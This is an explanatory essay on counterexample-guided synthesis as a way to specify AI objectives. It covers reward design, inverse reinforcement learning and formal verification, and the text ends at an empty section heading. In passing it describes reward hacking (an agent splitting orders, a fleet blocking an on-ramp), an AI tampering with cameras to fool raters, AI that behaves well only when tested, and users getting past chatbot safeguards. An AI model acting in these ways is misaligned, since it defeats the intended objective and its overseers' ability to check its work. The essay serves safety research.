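# Counterexample-guided synthesis as a way of specifying AI objectives

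## How a counterexample loop works

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a method for getting a computer to write programs. A programmer supplies a program with gaps in it. One piece of software fills the gaps, and another looks for an input on which the completed program fails. If it finds one, the first fills the gaps again in a way that avoids that failure. This repeats until the second finds no more failures. A group at the University of California, Berkeley developed the method in the mid-2000s for short but intricate routines, such as the inner steps of ciphers. It is now one of the best-known techniques in program synthesis, the branch of computer science that derives programs from descriptions of what they should do.

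The target in that outline could be something other than a program, and a person could find the faults. An AI agent that shops or books travel for someone also needs a specification of what to pursue and where to stop, and few people could write theirs in full. They may find it easier to recognise a mistake. So a person might give the agent a partly written objective, watch what it does and object to whatever is wrong, while software revises the objective to fit the objections. Whether this would work depends on details of the loop that are easy to overlook. These are best learned from the program-writing version, where every part has an exact definition.

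### Programs with holes

*Sketching with Partial Programs*, a January 2006 draft by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, starts from the observation that programmers often know the general shape of a solution but get the details wrong. Its language lets the programmer write down the shape and leave the details as holes, each written as two question marks. This partial program is called a sketch, and a sketch with every hole filled is a completion. The programmer also writes a specification, usually a slow but obvious version of the same program or a set of tests that the completion has to pass.

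*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2013), a later and fuller account, gives the smallest example. The sketch is `y = x * ??`, and the specification is that y must equal x + x, so the hole, `??`, should be filled with 2.

A more useful sketch finds the rightmost 0 in a string of bits. A programmer may remember that the trick uses negation, a bitwise "and" and the addition of constants, but not which constants go where. The programmer can write `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, leaving a hole (`??`) for each constant. A plain loop that scans the bits one at a time can serve as the specification. The software fills the holes with 0 and 1 in less than a second. An unknown number can also pick an item from a list, so holes can stand for choices between statements, and a sketch can leave open a condition or the order of some steps. The software can only choose among the programs that the sketch describes.

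StreamBit, an earlier system from the same group, had programmers write their sketches as rules for rewriting code, but only one of its creators could write a non-trivial sketch this way. The group responded by using ordinary code with question marks in it instead. StreamBit's difficulty shows that a person has to be able to write the sketch before any loop can start.

### One hard search split into two

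The difficulty lies in the demand that a completion be right for every input. Write c for the values in the holes, x for an input, and Q(x, c) for the statement that the completion works on that input. The task is then to establish

∃c ∀x Q(x, c)

or in words: there exists a filling c such that, for all inputs x, the program works. Modern constraint engines are very good at the "there exists" part. Given a formula, they find values that make it true or report that there are none. The "for all" is what gets in the way.

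If a query doesn't require the solution to work for every input, the solver can return a useless one. The University of Washington lecture notes *Theory* give the example of passing c · x = x + x to a constraint engine with both c and x unknown. The engine returns c = 0, x = 0, which satisfies the equation, but the programmer wanted one c that works for every x. Brute force is also impractical. Solar-Lezama reports input spaces of 2³² for even simple sketches and up to 2¹²⁸ for others, and some sketches have more than 2³⁰⁰ completions. Solar-Lezama and colleagues classify the problem as harder than NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, whereas checking a single completion here means ruling out failure on every possible input.

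CEGIS gets round this by keeping a short list of inputs, E, and working on two smaller problems in turn.

1. The solver, the part of the loop that proposes completions, searches for a c that works on every input in E. Because E is finite, "every input in E" is only a long "and": Q(x₁, c) and Q(x₂, c) and so on. This is a plain "there exists" search over c.
2. The verifier, a program that checks candidates against the specification, holds that c fixed and searches for an input x on which Q(x, c) is false. This is a plain "there exists" search over x.
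3. If the verifier finds such an x, the loop adds it to E and returns to step 1. If it finds none, the loop stops and outputs c.

The University of Washington notes trace the run on the doubling example by hand. E starts empty, so the solver can choose any value for c, and it proposes c = 0. The verifier finds x = 1, where the program gives 0 and the specification requires 2. The solver then proposes c = 2, the only value that works for x = 1, and the verifier finds no counterexample. A larger sketch in the same notes computes the sign of a number and has five holes, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1, giving 243 possible completions. After two counterexamples, the inputs 5 and −3, the third candidate is correct.

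The loop can also end without a solution. If step 1 finds no c, then no completion of the sketch can meet the specification, because each one already fails on at least one of the few inputs collected so far. The person then has to widen the sketch. Solar-Lezama reports in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* (2009) that programmers easily leave out a choice that the solution needs. In a routine that reverses a list, for instance, many would forget to include "null" among the values a pointer can take. A sketch that fails this way can be harder to debug than an ordinary program.

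There is no general guarantee that a handful of inputs will be enough when there are billions. Solar-Lezama calls it an empirical hypothesis that a small set of inputs determines the solution for most sketches, and adds that one can build sketches that violate it and force the loop through every input. The evidence for the hypothesis is the loop's success on real problems, such as a sketch of the AES encryption cipher, where it found more than 1,024 constants, each 32 bits long, after analysing only 600 candidates. Part of the explanation is that the current candidate passes every input in E and fails on the counterexample, so each counterexample must cover something the earlier inputs missed. A randomly chosen test might not. Still, ciphers are an easier case because they have an exact specification and the programmer knows roughly what the answer looks like. Success there is weak evidence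 that a few inputs could determine someone's shopping habits, and even weaker evidence that they could determine someone's values.

The solver can be almost anything that proposes candidate solutions. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses a large language model as the solver. The model receives strings labelled as belonging or not belonging to a set, and proposes a regular expression, a pattern meant to match exactly the strings in that set. A verifier returns strings that the pattern wrongly matches or wrongly rejects, and the model revises the pattern.

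### What "no counterexample" means

The quality of the loop's final answer depends on what searches for failures and how. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, treat CEGIS as one of a family of methods in which a learner sends queries to an oracle, meaning whatever answers them. The oracle can be a verifier or a human judge, who looks at some behaviour and decides whether it was what they wanted. Jha and Seshia note that existing synthesis methods sometimes use human judges. They also stress that the oracle is something to design. In program synthesis, choosing the queries and the oracle is part of the solution, whereas machine learning researchers usually take their source of examples as given.

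Counterexample queries and correctness queries both present a candidate to an oracle and request a failure. Any failure returned by a counterexample query is real, but the oracle can miss failures, so finding none doesn't prove that the candidate is correct. A correctness query goes to an oracle that always returns a failure if one exists, so finding none is a proof.

Jha and Seshia model CEGIS with the weaker counterexample query because many working systems have nothing better. For some classes of program, no algorithm can decide in general whether the specification holds, and for others a complete check is possible but too slow. Solar-Lezama considers it an advantage that the loop can use incomplete checkers, such as automatic test generators, that can handle large programs. The checker in the original sketching system proves that a completion is correct for all inputs up to a size the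 programmer sets, but not for larger ones. Solar-Lezama and colleagues ran into this limit when they sketched Karatsuba's method for multiplying large numbers. Their system verified the completion for one small size in about a minute. To conclude that it was correct for every size, the programmer had to rely on their own knowledge that the algorithm does not change with size.

What counts as a failure also varies. If there is a single right program, an oracle can return any case where the candidate and that program disagree, including cases where the candidate fails to do something it should. Jha and Seshia call this an equivalence query. In a subsumption query, the oracle can return only cases where the candidate does something it should not do. This is sensible when the specification allows many different programs. But it leaves a large gap when a person has one particular rule in mind,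 because they cannot report what the candidate should do but doesn't.

### A shopping agent

Suppose an agent that buys household goods for someone needs a rule for when it may buy without asking. The sketch is a rule with two holes: *buy without asking if the price is at most ?1 and the seller's rating is at least ?2; otherwise ask.* The price limit can be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 dollars, and the minimum rating can be any whole number from 1 to 5, which gives 25 completions. The person would be happy with a limit of 60 dollars and a minimum rating of 4. They have never stated these numbers and only object when the agent buys something it should have asked about.

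The solver needs a rule for choosing among the completions that fit the objections so far. In this example, it picks the highest available price limit and, among the completions with that limit, the lowest rating.

| Round | Candidate (?1, ?2) | Purchase the person objects to | Completions that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 1) | 90 dollars, seller rated 5 | 20 |
| 2 | (80, 1) | 50 dollars, seller rated 3 | 14 |
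| 3 | (80, 4) | 70 dollars, seller rated 5 | 12 |
| 4 | (60, 4) | none | 12 |

Each objection removes every rule that would have allowed the same purchase, including rules the agent never tried. All five rules with a limit of 100 dollars allow the 90-dollar purchase from a seller rated 5, so the objection to that purchase removes them all. The objection to the 50-dollar purchase from a seller rated 3 removes the six rules with a limit of 60 or 80 dollars and a required rating of 3 or less. The objection to the 70-dollar purchase removes the last two rules with a limit of 80 dollars. In round 4, the solver proposes a limit of 60 dollars and a required rating of 4. This is the rule the person wanted, so they have no objection and the loop stops.

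After the three objections, twelve completions still fit: every rule with a limit of 20 or 40, plus (60, 4) and (60, 5). The agent arrived at the right one because the solver tries permissive rules first and the person did not object in round 4.

If the solver had instead started with the lowest limit and the highest rating, its first candidate would have been (20, 5). Under that candidate, the agent buys only items of up to 20 dollars from top-rated sellers and asks about everything else. The person would have approved of every purchase it made and raised no objection, so the loop would have stopped in round 1 with a nearly useless agent.

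Further complaints can remove only six of the twelve surviving rules. Those six have low price limits and lax rating requirements, so they would eventually buy something cheap from a badly rated seller. The rules (20, 4), (20, 5), (40, 4), (40, 5) and (60, 5) are too cautious. They never buy anything that the person would want to be asked about, so no number of complaints about wrong purchases can remove them. This happens because the person has an exact target in mind but has been answering a subsumption query.

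The remedy is to let people object to needless questions too. Suppose that after the third round they add that the agent should have bought a 50-dollar item from a seller rated 4 without asking. Only a rule with a limit of at least 60 and a required rating of 4 or less would have allowed that. Of the twelve remaining rules, only (60, 4) qualifies, so the order in which the solver tries them no longer matters. Complaints about bad purchases could not have singled out this rule, however many people made. People may not report needless questions, though, since a bad purchase costs money and an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds.

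A person reviewing a month of receipts is answering a counterexample query, but their silence doesn't prove that the candidate rule is right. In round 3 the candidate was (80, 4), which differs from what the person wanted only on items priced above $60 and up to $80 from sellers rated 4 or 5. The run in the table assumes that the agent bought such an item and that the person noticed. If the agent had bought nothing in that range before the person signed off, the person would have had nothing to object to, and the loop would have stopped one round early with the wrong rule.

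### When the target is an objective

The shopping rule is simple enough that the person could have read it and corrected the numbers directly. Objectives for AI agents are rarely this easy to read. The loop still runs for them, but with different parts.

At first, the specification exists only in a person's judgment. The intended objective is what that person wants the agent to pursue, whether or not it is written down. The formal framework partly allows for this, since Jha and Seshia let an oracle hold its specification implicitly, but it assumes that the specification is a fixed set of correct answers. A person may have no view about a 70-dollar purchase from a top-rated seller until one arrives, and may think differently about it a month later. Software also cannot run step 2 of the loop on a judgment in someone's head, searching 2³² possible inputs for one that the person would dislike.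 It can run that search on a written specification, but the written version may not match what the person intends.

The candidate also has to be turned into behaviour before anyone can judge it. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and the shopping rule was a small piece of a policy. Developers often specify an objective as a reward function, which gives the agent's behaviour a numerical score, and training or planning then looks for a policy that maximises that score. A sketch of a reward function might be "usefulness of the item, minus ?1 times its price, minus ?2 times the chance of having to return it". If the holes are filled with 0.3 and 2, nobody can tell that those values are wrong just by looking at them. Someone first has to train an agent on the completed function, or plan with it, so that the person can watch the resulting policy act.

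That extra step makes it harder to tell what an objection refutes. In ordinary CEGIS, a failing input proves the completion wrong. Here, a bad purchase may come from a bad reward function or from incomplete training on a good one, and the person can't tell which from the purchase alone. Approval is also weaker evidence, because two very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour in every situation the person sees.

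The step also allows reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the written objective while defeating the intended one. For example, if a reward function penalises any single purchase above 60 dollars made without asking, an agent trained on it could learn to split a 150-dollar order into three of 50. A person would probably catch this when reading the receipts, but might well miss it when reading the reward function. That is the best reason for judging behaviour instead of formulas, so long as the hack shows up in the receipts.

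Finally, the judge can be wrong. Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle answers every query correctly, and they contrast this with ordinary machine learning, which allows for some noise in the data and accepts approximate answers. A solver that treats every answer as final will permanently discard the right completion after one mistaken objection.

### Alignment proposals as candidates

Researchers have also run this kind of loop by hand in theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of "a plausible alignment algorithm" and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He is concerned with systems that deliberately deceive people and resist correction. One early candidate trains an AI to make plans whose predicted results, shown as video, look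 good to human raters. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, so the video looks excellent even though the actual results are not. The next proposal has to deal with that story and all the earlier ones.

A reply to the user Nisan, in the comments under the post, describes this as a counterexample-guided technique related to CEGIS. According to the reply, Christiano is trying to show that there is an alignment proposal that is safe in all plausible worlds. Proposals correspond to completions, and possible worlds to inputs. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, writes in a separate comment that "counterexample guided loops are great", and asks how anyone can tell when a failure story is compelling enough to justify going back for a new algorithm. Christiano answers that a story counts as plausible until someone shows that it is not. The counterexample in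 this loop is a narrative rather than an input that anyone can run, as a verifier would return. Filling in the narrative's details sometimes exposes a contradiction, in which case Christiano drops the story and backtracks.

The loop in the post searches for a general method of building safe AI rather than for one agent's objective, but it raises the same question of when the search can stop. Christiano gave a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible failure story. One reader pointed out that such a story could exist even if nobody had found it. Christiano replied that the difference does not matter until some proposal gets that far, which still seemed a long way off. Researchers would then try to explain why no failure story can exist. A sound explanation would answer a correctness query. Without one, they would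 have to keep looking for failures or for a better argument, and Christiano would by then give more weight to applied work.

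## The case for specifying objectives by correction

On the most hopeful view of the counterexample loop, correction alone can specify an objective, because people are better at spotting mistakes than at writing objectives. Developers already arrive at reward functions by trial and error, so the loop would only make an existing practice more systematic. Under certain assumptions, one can also calculate before the agent starts how many corrections it will ever need.

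### Spotting failures and writing rewards

Developers of robots and other trained agents usually propose a reward function, train a policy on it, watch the result and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that automate this loop. In most of them, a language model now writes the reward function. One such method, Eureka, produced eight reward functions for a simulated robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the checks on their code, but the policies trained on them ranged from one that succeeded 89% of the time to one that never succeeded.

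The same study suggests that spotting a failure can be much easier than writing a good reward. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, includes reward functions for walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine scored above 75% on these rewards, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. Someone who could not write a better reward can still see from a few seconds of video that this is not walking.

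The study had only two raters, both of them authors. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so in the way they expected. This supports the view more for glaring failures than for problems with how the robot did the task.

### A reward learned across many tasks

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. A single task can never identify that function, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behaviour in it. Someone who always takes the motorway to work may want to save time or may dislike traffic lights. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) give the agent a sequence of tasks and let it learn from its mistakes.

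The reward has two parts. The first, θ*, is unknown to the agent and stays the same in every task. It covers what the person always cares about, such as their health, their finances and obeying the law. The second, R, is specific to the current task, and the agent knows it. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ* includes courtesy to other drivers. A car that maximised only R might park successfully but box in other cars.

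Each round then goes as follows.

1. A task arrives, with its own environment and its own R.
2. The agent proposes a policy.
3. The person judges the policy's loss, which is how much less value it achieves than the best policy would. If the loss is no more than a fixed tolerance, ε, they say nothing.
4. If the loss is more than ε, the round counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy.

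An adversary may choose the tasks based on the agent's earlier choices. Any limit on mistakes that holds against such an adversary also holds for an ordinary sequence of tasks.

The person only has to say whether the loss exceeds ε, not how large it is. Amin and colleagues suggest that a suboptimal policy should not count as a mistake if the person fails to notice it. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but less so for a harm the person would object to if they knew about it.

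The reward must be a weighted sum of d features. A policy's value then depends only on x, a list of the average amount of each feature it produces. The value is (θ* + R) · x, the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its weight in θ* + R. This weighted sum is the sketch, and the d unknown weights in θ* are its holes.

### Why the mistakes run out

Each candidate for θ* is a point in d-dimensional space. Amin and colleagues assume that every weight lies between −1 and 1, so θ* is somewhere in a cube. Their solver draws an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, around the cube and acts as if its centre, c, were the true reward. It keeps the same ellipsoid until the person reports a mistake.

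Suppose the agent chose x and the person then demonstrated x*. Two things follow:

(θ* + R) · (x* − x) > ε, because the loss was more than ε

(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0, because x was the best option according to c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R:

(θ* − c) · (x* − x) > ε

The true reward must therefore lie on one particular side of a plane through the centre. The solver discards the half of the ellipsoid on the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. The centre of this new ellipsoid is the solver's next guess.

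The new ellipsoid has more than half the volume of the old one because it has to bulge past the flat cut. By a standard result in linear programming, its volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one. Each correction is therefore guaranteed to remove at least about 7% of the volume with 6 features, but only about 0.5% with 100.

The shrinking has to stop, because the solver never discards a reward very close to the true one. Any discarded reward θ satisfies (θ − c) · (x* − x) < 0. Subtracting this from the previous inequality gives (θ* − θ) · (x* − x) > ε. Amin and colleagues scale the features so that the absolute values of the entries in any x add up to at most 1, so those in x* − x add up to at most 2. θ must therefore differ from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. Every reward whose weights are all within ε/2 of those in θ* remains after all the corrections. Even if θ*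 is in a corner of the cube, the remaining rewards include a ball of radius ε/4.

The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, just large enough to contain the cube. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so over the whole process it can shrink by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the smallest possible shrinkage per mistake gives the bound:

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε)

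### How many corrections that means

On this scale the hidden weights can contribute at most 2 to any loss, so a tolerance of ε = 0.1 is a twentieth of that maximum. With 6 features, the bound at this tolerance is 84 × ln 98, or about 385 corrections. With 100 features it is about 121,000, which would take 33 years at ten corrections a day. A stricter tolerance adds comparatively few corrections, because ε appears only inside the logarithm.

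Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid mistakes. Their adversary asks about one weight at a time and sets R so that either answer is equally likely to be right. Any agent gets about half of these questions wrong, and each answer halves the range of only one weight. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least of order d log(1/ε). The table uses the constants from their proofs.

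| Features | ε | Mistakes the algorithm never exceeds | Expected mistakes an adversary can force on any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | about 385 | at least 3 |
| 6 | 0.01 | about 579 | at least 7.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 121,000 | at least 50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 168,000 | at least 125 |

The values in the last two columns differ widely. The 385 is a worst-case guarantee, and an ordinary sequence of tasks could produce far fewer mistakes.

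These figures assume that the person demonstrates a complete policy, but in practice people show one run of a task at a time. For this case, Amin and colleagues have the person check each action and step in when one loses more than ε of future value. The person then demonstrates the task from the state where the agent went wrong, since a fresh run might never reach that state. A single run is a noisy sample of a policy, so the solver averages a batch of corrections before each cut. The bound rises to order (d²/ε²) log(d/(δε)), up to smaller logarithmic terms, and holds with probability 1 − δ. At ε = 0.1, the extra factor of 1/ε² is 100, which turns hundreds of corrections into tens of thousands.

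Later work has improved the theory. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, considered a navigation service that recommends a route and then sees which one the driver takes. They bounded the total loss over T rounds instead of the number of large mistakes, and one of their algorithms keeps that loss to order d log T. In September 2026, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* presented a fast algorithm with a total loss of order d, regardless of T. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, lowered this to order √d, the best possible rate. Sakaue's algorithm has not been proven to run in practical time, but *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) reached the same rate in polynomial time a month later.

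If the total loss has a fixed limit, someone could use such an agent for decades without the loss exceeding it. The number of mistakes is limited too, since each one adds more than ε to the loss. But the proven limit can be large. Sakaue's bound is 2²¹√d for d features, or about 5 million for 6 features, in a setting where one round adds at most 2 to the loss. Sakaue did not try to make the constant small, and the result is about how the loss grows with the number of features. These algorithms also receive the person's preferred option in every round. Providing it takes no extra effort when the person is driving anyway, but it does when the agent is supposed to act in their place.

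An algorithm can keep making ever smaller mistakes forever even if their total size is finite. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) shows that some algorithms make only a finite number of mistakes when quantities come in whole units and one option is always uniquely best.

### Making no more mistakes and knowing the reward

An agent can stop making mistakes without having learned θ*. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration and learn almost nothing else about what the person cares about. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could produce another mistake, the agent's estimate of every weight is within ε of the truth. But a long period without mistakes doesn't show that the agent has reached that point, since the tasks so far may have been too similar.

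The agent can learn far more if it chooses the tasks well than if it takes them as they turn up. Amin and colleagues describe an artificial environment where, from each state s, the person can either stay for ever or move to a reference state worth 0. The choice shows whether θ*(s) + R(s) is above or below 0. Because the agent sets R, it can run a binary search on every state's reward at the same time. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, four demonstrations are enough to pin down every reward to within 0.1, however many states there are. However, each demonstration contains a separate answer for every state, so four could still be a lot of work.

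### What the guarantee assumes

Amin and colleagues' bound depends on the reward being linear in features the agent already has. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, no choice of weights will capture it. The agent must also know how its actions change the world (the dynamics), because otherwise it cannot work out which features a policy will produce.

The person has to be reliable, though some errors matter more than others. If they overlook a mistake, the solver discards nothing, and the true reward stays inside the ellipsoid. A bad demonstration can produce a cut that permanently excludes the true reward, as *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out for algorithms of this type. Some methods are more tolerant. In *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026), the extra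 loss depends on how bad the person's errors are, not how many they make.

Finally, the mistakes have to be survivable. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their severity, so a ruined dinner and a fatal crash each count as one. A person could in principle inspect a proposed policy before it runs, but in the version with single runs, the agent has already acted by the time the person objects. For a self-driving car, the corrections would therefore have to happen mostly in simulation, and somebody would have to decide which situations to simulate.

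### A written reward as evidence

One way to decide is to ask which situations the designer had in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only those terrains. She doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function does not penalise it, and a robot that optimises the function as written may drive into the lava.

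"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they tested. If the designer, Alice, tested her robot only on maps without lava, the robot can work backwards from the reward she wrote to the rewards she might have meant. A reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour on her maps, so if the two were equally plausible at the start, they remain so. The robot then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, which makes it go around the lava.

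Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps, comparing a robot that treated its reward as evidence of the designer's goal with one that took the reward literally. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder version, the robots had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. The robot that treated the reward as evidence still entered lava less often. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as a known terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

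Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot cautious enough to avoid whatever its designer never considered will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would remedy this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea with a fixed training environment, and later work varied the environment.

### Choosing what to show the designer

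*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) starts from how engineers design rewards for self-driving cars. An engineer writes a reward that works in a few traffic scenes, eventually comes across a scene where it fails, and revises it. Some of these failures turn up only after the car is on the road. The paper's system looks for such scenes during development and shows them to the engineer.

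It needs a model of how the designer's reward relates to the true one. Write w for the reward the designer wrote, w* for the true reward, and M₁ to Mₙ for the environments the designer looked at. The model is

P(w | w*, M₁, …, Mₙ) ∝ exp(β × total true reward earned in M₁, …, Mₙ by a car that maximises w)

A larger β represents a more skilful designer. The formula includes only the environments on the list, so w is evidence only about the ones the designer considered. Applying Bayes' rule to the model gives a probability for each candidate w*.

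The system then chooses the next environment by its expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty about w* minus the uncertainty expected after the designer responds to that environment. Suppose two candidates for w* are equally likely, and one penalises driving near traffic cones much more than the other. Both produce the same driving on a road without cones, so the designer's response there would provide no information. If the road has a cone that one candidate would make the car brake for and the other would make it squeeze past, the response could identify the correct candidate, providing a full bit of information.

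In CEGIS the verifier searches for a failure of the current candidate, while He and Dragan's system searches for disagreement among all the candidates that remain plausible. This tends to find failures too, because where plausible rewards lead to different driving, the current one has a good chance of being wrong. The designer can respond with a reward that works in every environment so far, or with one for the new environment alone. The second option comes from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which the robot combines rewards that a designer wrote separately for each environment.

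The test task was to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features:

- deviation from the target speed
- steering and acceleration effort
- distance from the centre of the target lane
- closeness to other cars
- closeness to obstacles
- driving outside the fences

Different starting positions gave about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment, far too many for a designer to check by hand. For each proposal, the system compared 64 candidate environments using 500 sampled rewards, which took about four minutes.

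He and Dragan first simulated the designer, so they knew the true reward. Over nine rounds, they compared their method with choosing environments at random and choosing the most crowded roads, measuring performance on 500 deployment environments. Their method did better than both (p < 0.05), whether the simulated designer wrote one reward for all the environments or a separate one for each. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

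They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After ten minutes of practice with the features, the experts designed rewards over four rounds with each of the three methods and three random seeds, for 36 designs in all. Nobody knew the true reward here, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation: driving too fast, driving too slowly, uncomfortable manoeuvres, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. The rewards designed with their method led to the fewest violations on average. In some of the scenes that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car committed none of these violations but only narrowly avoided a collision, so an automatic search for violations would have missed those scenes.

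This is good evidence that choosing the situations well makes correction more efficient, but weaker evidence that the resulting reward is safe. The deployment environments placed the other cars within a narrower range than the development environments, so the test did not include surprises from outside the simulator. He and Dragan also assume that some setting of the weights produces the desired driving everywhere, and that the designer has a realistic collection of environments to draw on.

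### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

The more recent *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) treats the true reward as the designer's rough version plus an unknown correction, and learns only the correction. The method trains a policy on the current reward and shows a judge its behaviour next to that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. The judge says which is better. Where the judge disagrees with the designer's reward, the method is biased towards lowering the score of the worse behaviour rather than raising the score of the better one. Where they agree, it changes the reward as little as possible.

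Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on four tasks where the written reward leads to reward hacking. In one, a fleet of self-driving cars has to keep a motorway flowing, and its reward is the average speed of traffic. The fleet learns to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the others down. The other tasks are setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and watering tomatoes in a simple grid world. After the first round of judgments, no competing method, including those that learned a reward from scratch, significantly outperformed theirs on any task. On every task except traffic, their method significantly beat each competitor in at least one round. It worked even with a random reference policy.

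The method also has a modest proven guarantee. If the judge makes no errors and compares every relevant pair of behaviours, once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. That rules out the worst reward hacking, but a policy could meet this standard and still be far from what the person wanted. In the experiments, software generated the judgments from the true reward, so the results show how well the method uses good corrections, but not whether people would supply them. A repaired reward can also fail later. In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when training continued well beyond the amount used during the repairs.

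Software is also replacing human judges in reward design. Several methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* use a model to score video of the agent. In that study, the model scored some clips in which the camera angle hid whether the task had succeeded. People who inspected the clips noticed the problem and had them rendered again.

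## The case for a formal checker

A person reviewing an agent's behaviour can report the failures they notice but cannot certify that none remain. On a second view of the counterexample loop, the counterexamples should therefore come from a verifier that works from a formal specification and a model of the world. When such a verifier finds no failure, it has proved that none exists, at least in the model.

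### What testing can miss

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for AI systems in general. Seshia, who developed the theory of oracles and queries with Jha, is one of its 17 authors. The paper notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also hold only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once every million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. An AI system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

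Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridges are an easier case, though, because everyone agrees that they should stay up.

Ordinary testing can miss failures even in a toy problem. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) studied cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The reward is one point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so it fully covers the safety requirement. They picked six policies with near-perfect scores, but their verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One policy failed from 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. A test with 1,000 random starts would have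 about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

### What a proof needs

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee needs three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in that model.

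Unlike most reward functions, a safety specification must be something an agent can satisfy completely. A delivery agent rewarded for speed can always gain by going a little faster, but one required to deliver fewer than 1% of parcels late has nothing more to gain once it complies. Dalrymple and colleagues want this limit because it removes the pressure to keep optimising, which drives reward hacking.

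The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has a 0.1% error rate, a proof covering 200 steps gives about 82% confidence. People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy, but fewer policies can pass.

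Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it should also be possible to build an accurate enough world model. This is their reply to critics who may object that the world is too complex to model. However, an accurate model inside a neural network is of little use to an auditor who cannot read it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that models of complex systems such as people may have to be less accurate to stay readable.

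"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 0 has no specification, and level 7 encodes everything people might want in every context. A pool of human judges relying on intuition is level 1, and hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties are level 3. Engineers already write such rules for aircraft and medical devices. A rule that stops a chatbot from giving harmful advice is much harder to write, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything.

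### Learning a reward with a model checker

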